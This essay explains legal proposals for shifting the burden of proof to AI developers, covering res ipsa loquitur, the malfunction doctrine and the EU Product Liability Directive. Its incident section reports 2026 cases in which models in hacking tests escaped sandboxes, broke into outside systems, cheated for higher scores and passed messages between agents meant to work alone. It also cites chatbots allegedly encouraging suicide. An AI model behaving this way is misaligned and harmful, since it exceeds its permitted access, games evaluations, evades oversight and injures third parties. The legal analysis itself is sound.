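# Reversing the burden of proof for AI developers when harmful emergent behaviour appears

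## What a burden of proof is, and what counts as emergent harm

A burden of proof is the legal rule that decides who has to prove a disputed fact, and who loses if nobody can. In a civil case, where one party sues another for compensation, the burden is usually on the claimant, the party who alleges harm. A pedestrian who sues a driver, for example, must prove that the driver was careless. This works reasonably well when both sides have access to the facts. It works less well for AI systems, because the injured person sees only what the system did, while the developer, the company that built or trained it, holds the training data, test results and logs that might explain why. Some harmful behaviour is also behaviour that nobody at the company wanted or wrote into the system.

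Some lawyers and legislators would therefore move part of the burden to the developer. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's research centre, had already concluded that liability rules needed revision to lighten the burden on victims. The issue became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several US senators for civil and criminal liability. In November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported a suit against OpenAI over one of the break-ins.

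A less dramatic, hypothetical case shows the problem better. An AI assistant holds 100 million conversations a month, and in a normal month its users send in 200 reports of harmful advice, such as a wrong dose of a medicine. The developer updates the model, and the next month users send in 320 reports. The developer didn't mean to make the advice worse, and outsiders can't see what the update changed. A user who followed some of that advice and fell ill goes to court. The question is what the user should have to prove and what the developer should have to prove. Whether chance could explain the rise in reports is a separate question of arithmetic.

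### Two burdens and one standard

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties that usually, but not always, fall on the same party. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider a point. If a user suing a developer offers no evidence that the developer was careless, an American judge can end the case before it reaches a jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court once the evidence is in, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

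English and American civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not. The English call this standard the balance of probabilities, the Americans the preponderance of the evidence. If *p* is the probability of carelessness given all the evidence, the claimant wins when *p* is above one half and loses when it is one half or less. (Some continental courts, Germany's among them, want a civil judge to reach something closer to conviction, so more cases there end with the point unproved.)

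The burden of persuasion matters most when facts are missing. In the formula, moving it to the developer changes only the result of a tie, since the claimant now wins at *p* = 0.5 as well as above it. But courts rarely see evenly balanced evidence; far more often they have too little of it. A judge who cannot tell how something happened finds the point not proved, rather than assigning it *p* = 0.5, and whoever had to prove it loses. Outsiders making claims about the inside of an AI model usually lack the facts to prove them.

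### Fault, defect and causation

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three kinds of liability claim, which differ in what the claimant has to prove. In a fault-based claim, the claimant must identify the standard of care the defendant should have met and show that the defendant fell short of it, for example in designing, testing, updating or monitoring the system. In a product liability claim, the defendant's care does not matter, but the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault or a defect, only that a risk for which the defendant is responsible materialised and caused the damage.

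All of these involve causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the fault or defect. For the assistant's user, the advice must have caused the illness, and whatever was wrong with the update must have caused the advice. The second link is difficult to establish because the assistant also gave some harmful advice before the update.

The gap between fault and defect is wider for machines than for people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a 1957 American case about a pedestrian who had crossed the road improperly, in which the court observed that even an efficient driver is not a mechanical robot. The remark implies that a robot has to be safe, while a person only has to be reasonably careful. A defect is not always easier to prove than fault, though. American courts often expect the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided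 the harm, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues think this can be beyond a victim's means when the product is a complex AI system.

Accidents can also happen despite reasonable care, and a developer who can show that it took every reasonable precaution wins a fault case wherever the burden of proof lies. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

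### From ordinary proof to strict liability

Three rules fall between ordinary proof, where the claimant must prove everything, and strict liability, where fault is irrelevant. Each takes effect only once the claimant has established a particular fact, called the trigger. In the example, the trigger might be the jump in reports.

A permissive inference allows, but does not require, the judge or jury to conclude from the trigger that the developer was careless. It satisfies the claimant's burden of production but does nothing more. Jurors may reason this way without much encouragement. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy warns companies that juries may treat unexpected AI conduct as a foreseeable sign of inadequate safeguards.

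Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant has proved the trigger, the court must find against the developer unless the developer produces evidence to the contrary. If it does, the presumption no longer applies and the claimant must persuade the court in the ordinary way, though the court can still weigh the jump in reports as evidence. In practice, this makes the developer disclose its internal records. The presumption's effect depends heavily on how much evidence the developer must produce to rebut it.

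Under a reversed burden, the developer has to disprove fault, defect or causation, whichever the rule covers. It loses if the matter stays in doubt, so producing some evidence is not enough.

| Rule | Claimant proves the jump in reports, developer offers nothing | Evidence on fault is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | Claimant must still prove fault | Claimant loses |
| Permissive inference | Court may find fault | Claimant loses |
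| Rebuttable presumption | Court must find fault | Claimant loses, once the developer has produced evidence |
| Reversed burden | Court must find fault | Developer loses |
| Strict liability | Fault does not matter | Makes no difference; developer pays if the claimant proves that its system did the harm |

The first three rules give the same result in a tie, so for a developer with good records the large step is from a presumption to a reversed burden. Writers on the subject often blur this step. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes what it calls a rebuttable presumption for AI models that derive mainly from an earlier model whose training infringed copyright. This is a reversed burden, because the later developer could not lawfully sell its model without demonstrating that the model had an independent and lawful origin. The paper gives the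 usual reason for shifting a burden, which is that the developer has "unique and low-cost access" to the evidence. However, its trigger is a court's ruling that the earlier training was unlawful, which is much firmer than a run of bad months.

The table's order of severity holds for fault, but not always for causation. If nobody can tell whether the update caused the user's illness, the developer must pay under a reversed burden that extends to causation, but not under strict liability that leaves the claimant to prove causation. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer strict liability, at the bottom of the table, to the reversed burden above it.

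### Why outsiders struggle to explain emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that no one specified and that arises from training or from interaction between systems. When a conventional program goes wrong, an expert can in principle find the instruction that somebody wrote to cause it. A developer who uses machine learning doesn't write that instruction, because the behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a mathematical model's many numerical parameters until the model fits a large body of data. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, the model learns correlations, so it can fail when conditions differ from those in the data. Vision systems, for instance, misread familiar objects in unfamiliar light. Interaction between systems can also produce emergent behaviour, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that run them.

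Harmful behaviour that no one specified may still have been foreseeable. A developer may know that its models tend to misbehave in a certain way and still be unable to say when they will. Emergence makes the cause hard to find, but it does not by itself establish whether the developer was at fault.

Opacity is the most obvious reason. Fernández Llorca and colleagues quote an expert group that advised the European Commission, which thought that tracing how an AI system got from input to output could be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive". They find that an expert would have trouble proving fault or defect even in the best case for the victim, where the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs. If they are right, a right to see the documents would not fully solve the problem. Their cases were cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools,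 all chosen because they can do physical damage, so the conclusion applies to chat assistants only by analogy.

Continual updating can also make a defect harder to prove. Product liability, in the form Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe, depends on a defect that was present when the product went on the market. That works for a product that stays the same after sale, such as a kettle, but the assistant in the example may have changed again before the user starts a legal claim. To show that the update made the difference, an expert would want to run the same conversation on both versions. A system that keeps learning in use may have no fixed version to compare.

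Claimants also have to work out whom to sue, because the supply chain can involve several companies. One may collect the data, others label it, supply the training software or build the model, and another, the deployer, uses the finished system in its own business. Each can blame the others. Sometimes the claimant cannot even name the deployer. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used open-source software project, after the project rejected the agent's code. The man behind the agent later came forward, still anonymously, and according to The Decoder he maintains that he neither commissioned the article nor read it before it appeared. Responsibility is even harder to trace when developers train new models on the output of old ones, and this difficulty led Mukherjee and Chang to their proposal.

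### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. The company was about as well equipped to investigate as any victim could be. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and rebuilt the timeline within hours. They established that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but could not tell which model it used.

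Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken in during an internal test of hacking ability. They had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and gone looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" and traces them to several habits, including cheating for a higher score, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, and passing messages between agents that were meant to work alone. OpenAI found that such cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded it, but said only that this "may have contributed".

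The same account contains the evidence a claimant's lawyer would most want. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI already ran monitoring software on much of its other work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August, after it had investigated and learned what to look for, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the software it had in July would have done so. A court might or might not call the lack of monitoring negligence, but the facts came from OpenAI's files, and Hugging Face could hardly have learned them from its own logs.

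OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, Claude entered the real systems of outside organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

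Anthropic had every record of these incidents and still struggled to explain them. In July it judged them more an operational failure than a failing in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that judgement in a later assessment, after finding that the models' reasoning had leaned towards the convenient conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic searched the models' training for the source of this bias but "did not find a definitive root cause". It also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

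An injured organisation could probably make its case without proving the root cause. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and courts have long known how to handle an ordinary lapse like leaving open a connection that should have been closed. Without such a lapse, as in a product that people are meant to use online, only the model's disposition, which Anthropic could not trace, would be left to explain the harm.

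It is unclear how often such incidents happen. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by a group of campaigning organisations, alleges that leading AI companies have been investigating thousands of comparable events, but no court has tested the claim. Some victims learn of the harm late, and only from the developer. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that one of its models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports the police's complaint that the company had waited months to tell them.

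A break-in leaves traces on the victim's own machines, but the user of the invented assistant would start with the transcript of one conversation. The developer also holds the figures of 200 and 320, on which any presumption would rest.

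## Letting the accident itself count as evidence of negligence

The mildest proposal for helping a claimant who has only a transcript is to let the transcript count as evidence of negligence. If the system plainly malfunctioned, the claimant could take the case to a jury without proving how the developer built or tested it. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but would not have to. Courts have treated other accidents this way since the nineteenth century, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

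The phrase *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") entered the law with *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863. A barrel of flour fell from the defendant's warehouse onto a pedestrian, who could not say why it fell. The defendant argued that he could not be liable without direct evidence. Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) quotes the reply of the judge, Chief Baron Pollock, that in certain cases "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence". Barrels seldom fall out of warehouses when the people inside are careful, and those people are the ones who can find out what happened.

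Later courts applied the doctrine to overturned stagecoaches, an airliner's autopilot and empty parked cars that rolled downhill. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) adds the case of a surgeon who left a pad inside a patient's abdomen. The patient had no direct proof of how the pad got there, but the doctrine made such proof largely unnecessary.

### The tests, and which burden moves

Nearly every American state recognises the doctrine, but courts describe its conditions differently. Under the older description, the claimant must show that whatever caused the injury was in the defendant's "exclusive control". Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites section 328D of the Second Restatement of Torts for this test. (The Restatements are summaries of American case law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow.) The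 section itself seems less strict, since the passage Casey quotes requires only evidence that sufficiently rules out intervention by anyone else. William Prosser, who led the drafting of that Restatement, called the talk of exclusive control "misleading and pernicious". For example, if a car's axle suddenly breaks, suspicion falls on whoever supplied the car, even though the driver was in control of it.

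Section 17 of the Third Restatement drops the control requirement. A court may infer negligence if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because a "class of actors" has been careless, and the defendant belongs to that class.

For AI systems, the better test is whether the chatbot's behaviour is of a kind ordinarily caused by a developer's carelessness. The user writes the prompt, the deployer writes the standing instructions, and the developer may run the model on its own servers or may have given it away for others to run. Ramakrishnan thinks control is therefore weak evidence of whether the developer was negligent. Everyone has some idea of why barrels fall, but it is harder to say what ordinarily causes a chatbot's behaviour, because judges have only a few years' experience of language models and very few decided cases.

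The doctrine varies in strength. Casey reports that in most states it is a permissive inference, which meets only the burden of production, and in a few it is a rebuttable presumption. Dickinson describes a stronger version, a presumption of carelessness that, taken literally, reverses the burden of proof and requires the defendant to show adequate care. Ramakrishnan mainly proposes a permissive inference, but also mentions a more aggressive version that would reverse the burden of persuasion. A developer with respectable test records and no explanation for what its model did could win under the main proposal and lose under the aggressive one.

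### Products that malfunction

Product liability has a counterpart to res ipsa loquitur, the malfunction doctrine, which lets a claimant prove that a product had a defect without identifying the defect. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the claimant has to show that the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and that other causes were not solely responsible for it in this case. The court may then infer that the product was defective when the defendant sold it, whereas res ipsa loquitur lets a court infer that the defendant was negligent. If a refrigerator catches fire in an empty kitchen, for example, the owner doesn't have to find the faulty wire.

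A court has already applied the same kind of reasoning to software. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a federal court in California let the case go ahead in 2013 even though, as Dickinson notes, the claimants' expert could not identify with certainty a bug that would open the throttle. But nobody disputes what a car should do when the driver has not pressed the accelerator, and many AI claimants will lack that advantage.

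Two American senators want to write the malfunction doctrine into federal law for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* announced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), contains an inference clause that follows section 3 almost word for word. When an incident meets the same two conditions, "it may be inferred" that a defect caused the harm, "without proof of a specific defect". The word "may" makes the inference permissive, and the claimant would still have to prove the case as a whole on the usual standard.

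The clause is oddly drafted. It applies to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care over design, yet it lets the court infer a defect rather than a lack of care. It does not mention the bill's separate strict liability claim for defective products. A claimant who relied on the clause might therefore still have to argue that the defect shows a lack of care. The defect must also have existed "at the time of sale or distribution", an awkward condition for an assistant that its developer keeps updating.

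Senator Dick Durbin introduced the bill with Senator Josh Hawley on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have gone no further. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

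### Robots that keep records

Casey argues that nobody has to search a machine's millions of lines of code to find fault, a task many legal scholars assumed would be nearly impossible. The cameras, radar and laser sensors that a self-driving car needs to find its way also leave a detailed record of the moments before a crash. Investigators can use this record to reconstruct the accident and infer fault from what the car did. A court can then draw a conclusion about the car's software without examining it, just as a court could draw one about what happened inside Boadle's warehouse without going in.

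The evidence comes from California, where manufacturers must report accidents involving the self-driving cars they test. They reported at least 120 between 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of them the car was driving itself. According to Casey, investigators assigned fault in every case without access to the software.

That is a good record, but it gives claimants limited support. The automated system was at fault in only two of the 86 accidents. The logs mainly showed that the developers were not at fault, so the inference against a machine has hardly been tested. Casey acknowledges that nobody had formally applied res ipsa loquitur in any of these cases.

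A detailed record can also leave room for argument. In December 2017 a test car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, began to change lanes in San Francisco, turned back, and struck a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who sued General Motors, claiming that the car had driven negligently. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief, relying on dashcam footage that Uber had released, blamed the pedestrian for stepping out of the shadows. Casey uses the case to warn against treating robot drivers too much like human ones. A machine with radar and lasers does not depend on street lighting as a person does.

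If nothing in the record explains the accident, Casey would let the claimant's case go forward on the accident alone and let the manufacturer produce evidence to clear itself. A manufacturer with no such evidence would risk a jury finding it liable. Used this way, the doctrine pressures developers to disclose what they know without shifting the burden of persuasion.

A chatbot transcript is in one way a better record than any car's log, because it contains every word of the exchange. But someone reconstructing a crash can use traffic rules to work out which driver had to give way, and there are few settled rules about what a chatbot may say to a lonely teenager or a patient asking about pills. Before a court can infer negligence from a chatbot's behaviour, it needs some way to decide which behaviour counts as a malfunction.

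### A malfunction doctrine for behaviour

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, considers a chatbot that actively encourages a child to commit suicide, or one that confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her. Ramakrishnan argues that in such cases the claimant should reach the jury on the issue of carelessness by proving what the model did, without needing expert testimony or documents about the developer's precautions.

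He accepts that a claimant with facts as strong as these could probably find evidence of negligence in the end, but he worries about the cost of finding it. Long searches and uncertain results reduce the settlement the claimant can expect, and may put some people off suing at all. A particular problem is that a claimant could have every relevant document and still find no expert willing to explain them to a jury. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the developers or used to, and some of those who left probably still hold shares. Independent testing organisations rely on the developers' goodwill for access to the models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

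One can also fairly argue that the inference is usually correct. If a model behaves outrageously, either the developer skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The strength of the inference depends on how often the same thing happens to careful developers. A developer that took care loses little, since it can show the jury its test results and still has the benefit of the doubt.

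Judges could make this change without new legislation. That should appeal even to Dickinson, who opposes nearly all technology-specific legislation and counts res ipsa loquitur among courts' existing tools. As a warning, he cites early laws on lifts, including a New York rule that barred women from operating them before seven in the morning. Ramakrishnan supports the doctrine but also wants advanced AI to be regulated, so people can support it while disagreeing about how much regulation AI needs.

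He offers two definitions of a malfunction, and courts could adopt either or both. Under the unlawful-conduct definition, a model malfunctions when it acts much as a human agent might and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong like fraud). Under the safety-expectation definition, it malfunctions when it violates a user's or third party's clear or concrete expectation of safety.

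The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably count as a malfunction under the unlawful-conduct definition, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it. This would be true even though the models were in an internal test and OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face anything. Product liability might not cover such a case, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers to work within negligence law.

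A claimant who proves carelessness must still show that the developer owed a duty of care, and American negligence law rarely recognises a duty to protect others from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering someone's database, damages nothing, and leaves the owner with a large bill for investigating the intrusions. He thinks courts would have to create a new duty before the owner could recover anything. Hugging Face might well face the same obstacle.

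### The chatbot suicide suits

Claims like these are already in the courts. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. In January 2026 news broke that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether anyone had been negligent. Ramakrishnan reads the judge's refusal as some initial evidence that such claimants can get to a jury under the existing rules. This evidence is rather thin, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, and the claimant doesn't have to produce proof until later.

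The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. It also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of the underlying model to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan, writing in 2026, still describes these claims as allegations.

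If ChatGPT did encourage the suicide, it malfunctioned under both definitions. California makes it a crime to deliberately encourage someone to commit suicide, and few safety expectations are clearer than that a chatbot will not do this to a child. The family could therefore get the question of carelessness to a jury without any evidence about the launch. They would still have to prove causation, meaning that Adam would have lived if the chatbot had responded differently, and an inference that the developer was careless would not help them prove that.

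Some scholars value negligence suits because they bring out information about what companies did. If claimants could win on the transcript alone, they might stop looking for that information. Ramakrishnan replies that the Raines and other families have every reason to look for it, because evidence of egregious conduct increases the damages a jury is likely to award. Their complaints are weak support for this, since the families wrote them when they could not count on winning with the transcript alone. He also thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs so that the public can learn more about AI companies.

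Courts will have many chances to consider this idea. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private claimants, on various grounds, in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI the same week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

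### When no single answer is outrageous

The invented assistant, whose monthly reports rose from 200 to 320, is a harder case. Suppose the user who fell ill had taken a wrong dose on its advice. A pharmacist who gets a dose wrong has usually made a mistake rather than committed a crime or an intentional tort, so the unlawful-conduct definition does not apply.

The safety-expectation definition looks more promising, since people expect a dose to be right. But if every wrong dose violates a clear expectation, then the assistant was also malfunctioning regularly before the update, and all of those cases would go to a jury whether or not anything had changed. If users expect only that errors will be rare, a rate of 3.2 reports in a million conversations may well meet that expectation, and no one can prove otherwise from a single transcript. Some wrong doses, such as ten times the safe amount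 for a baby, would be egregious on their own, but most would not.

Neither definition uses the rise in reports as the trigger. A court could stretch the safety-expectation definition to cover it by reasoning that users expect an update not to make a product more dangerous. The claimant would then need the monthly figures, which the developer holds. Even with those figures, the claimant would have to account for the reports, probably most of the 320, that would have come in without the update.

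Dickinson describes a standard from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that does use rates. An AI system is reasonable at a task if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone who does the task, human or machine. By that measure, the assistant could become 60 per cent worse and still be reasonable if doctors, pharmacists and rival assistants did even worse on average.

The behavioural malfunction doctrine therefore gives the most help to the claimants who need it least. Someone with an appalling transcript can probably find evidence of negligence without the doctrine, though at some expense. A user who was given a plausible but wrong dose has no such transcript and no easy way to get that evidence, and the doctrine does little about either problem.

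### Discretion and imperfect safeguards

English experience suggests that the doctrine may also be unreliable. English lawyers still disagree about whether res ipsa loquitur is a rule of law or just a way of reasoning about evidence, and Lord Shaw remarked that nobody would have called it a principle if it had not been in Latin. Much depends on the judge. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong treatment for reasons that no doctor could have detected, one judge may think the error inexcusable and infer negligence, and another may not. The patient has to decide whether to sue without knowing which judge will hear the case. Judges would probably be most willing to infer negligence from the grossest errors, leaving other patients without a remedy.

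This is a serious objection to Ramakrishnan's proposal in particular, because much of the benefit he expects comes from predictability. A claimant can't bargain for a better settlement using an inference that the judge may refuse to allow. The unlawful-conduct definition meets the objection fairly well, since the criminal law already lists most of the relevant conduct. The safety-expectation definition leaves judges with much of their old discretion, because they would have to decide which expectations are clear or concrete.

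Another objection is that the doctrine could turn every failure of a safety measure into a malfunction. American product law treats a manufacturing defect as a departure from the manufacturer's intended design, and malfunctions can naturally be understood the same way. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate under certain physical conditions, so an airbag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. AI developers, however, often define a safety measure by its result, as in "filter harmful content". Any harmful answer that gets through then departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter is. If the assistant's developer adds a filter that catches nineteen wrong doses out of twenty, the one it misses would count as a malfunction, but the same wrong dose from a rival's product with no filter would not. The rule would therefore penalise developers for trying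 to make their products safer.

The objection is strongest where the malfunction leads to strict liability, because the developer then pays however careful it was. It has less force against an inference of negligence, since the developer can tell the jury how well the filter works, though it may have to go to trial to do so. Ramakrishnan's definitions also do not refer to what the developer intended. One way to repair the product rule is to ask whether the system performed more dangerously than properly warned consumers would expect, which is close to his safety-expectation definition. Under that test, developers could easily take the precaution of warning everyone that the assistant makes mistakes. Such a warning might well defeat the claim over the wrong dose, but it would hardly lead a parent to expect a chatbot to encourage suicide.

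### How jurors share out the fault

Getting a case to a jury helps a plaintiff less if the jury blames someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each judge two of four written cases about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and the deletion of a business's files. Participants first divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide it again.

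Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it includes people who scaled up all the other shares in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim or the user came out worse than under proportional scaling in 26 of 95 answers, including 13 in which the victim did. Some of the shifts were large. Two participants initially divided the blame for one case in the same way: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. One then moved all 15 points to the deployer, while the other raised the victim to 25 and the user to 45, and cut the deployer to 30.

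The study did not test res ipsa loquitur, and its participants decided alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors. In two of its four cases, the deployer had, by design, not contributed to the harm. The study still points to a weakness in a permissive inference, which lets jurors find the developer careless but does not stop them from thinking that the machine was mostly to blame. California already forbids defendants to argue that an AI system acted autonomously, as Ramakrishnan notes, but jurors can think of that themselves. In many states the claimant's own share of the fault reduces the damages, and in some a claimant who is half to blame gets nothing. The assistant's user is also the victim, so any fault that jurors shifted to either role would count against the claimant.

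## Presuming a defect when the product is too complex to prove one

A permissive inference is little help to the user who took a plausible but wrong dose. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect in some circumstances, and in others to presume that the defect caused the damage. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

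Like other product liability rules, the directive covers products rather than conduct, so its presumptions never concern fault. A developer cannot rebut them merely by showing that it worked carefully. A product can be defective because it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or falls short of a legal safety requirement.

The best argument for presuming a defect is that a right to see the developer's documents may not be enough to prove one. If Fernández Llorca and colleagues are right that even experts would struggle with a cooperative defendant's files, a claimant could get full disclosure and still lose the case. When nobody can find the cause, someone has to bear the loss, and the developer profits from the system and has the best chance of finding out what went wrong.

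The directive lists software among products, and its preamble extends this to AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether such software is a product. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University gives the example of an online gambling application that counted as a product in one state but not in another, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026).

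Claimants may also have more than one party to sue. If a deployer builds a defective model into its product and this makes the product defective, the deployer and the model's developer are both liable, and the claimant can recover the whole sum from either. When the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative. A developer cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use, and it does not pay less because a third party contributed to the harm. The claimant's own fault can still reduce the award, so in Europe too, a developer has a reason to blame the user.

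### Getting at the developer's evidence

Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible and asks for the defendant's evidence, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. This is a larger change in much of continental Europe than it would be in the United States, where the parties to a lawsuit can already demand each other's documents. The developer can also request evidence from the claimant, such as the rest of the user's conversations with the assistant, if it shows that it needs that evidence for its defence.

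Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. It can protect them by controlling how people use the material during and after the case. The court can also order a party to present its evidence in a form that others can easily understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This may help a claimant more than access to several million lines of logs.

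Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has. According to the preamble, a defendant may have to compile new documents from existing material, so the assistant's developer might have to produce monthly totals it had never drawn up. But the article does not require a defendant to run new experiments, and a developer cannot disclose logs it never kept, so disclosure places the greatest burden on developers with good records.

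### What triggers each presumption

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove defect, damage and causation. It then lists the exceptions.

| Trigger | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 obliges it to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the damage that occurred | Defect |
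| An obvious malfunction caused the damage, in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumption for non-disclosure works as a penalty. A developer can keep its test results secret, but the court will then treat the product as defective unless the developer proves otherwise by other means.

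The safety rule has to be one meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer's breach of a cybersecurity rule, for example, would not help someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine. The EU's AI Act is the obvious source of such rules for AI, but most of its detailed requirements are for systems it classes as high-risk, which do not ordinarily include general chat assistants.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the American malfunction doctrine but, unlike that doctrine, is mandatory for courts. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide would probably qualify too. One that recommends a slightly wrong dose probably would not, since the user who followed the advice evidently saw nothing odd about it.

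The rule on excessive difficulty is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty, which would take much the same expertise as proving the defect. Most people injured by a large AI model should be able to meet this condition.

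The other condition, that a defect or causal link is "likely", is harder to interpret. In Ireland, which uses the same civil standard as England, a claimant who shows that a defect is more likely than not has already proved it and doesn't need the presumption. In Germany, which has a stricter standard, a claimant who shows a 60 per cent probability of a defect would ordinarily lose but could now win. So either "likely" means a probability below one half, or the rule changes little in countries with the lower standard of proof. The directive does not define the word, so the EU Court of Justice will probably have to decide what it means.

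### What it takes to rebut

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but Article 10 does not state how much evidence that takes. The amount required determines whether Article 10 creates rebuttable presumptions in the narrow sense or reverses the burden of proof. German procedural law generally leaves a statutory presumption standing until the other side proves the opposite, so a German court might treat Article 10 as reversing the burden. A court elsewhere could accept evidence that raises a serious doubt.

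A developer can dispute that the conditions for the presumption are met, arguing that the claimant could have proved the defect in the ordinary way or that the supposed malfunction was the result of tampering. It can also accept that the conditions are met and offer evidence, such as test results, that the system was safe enough.

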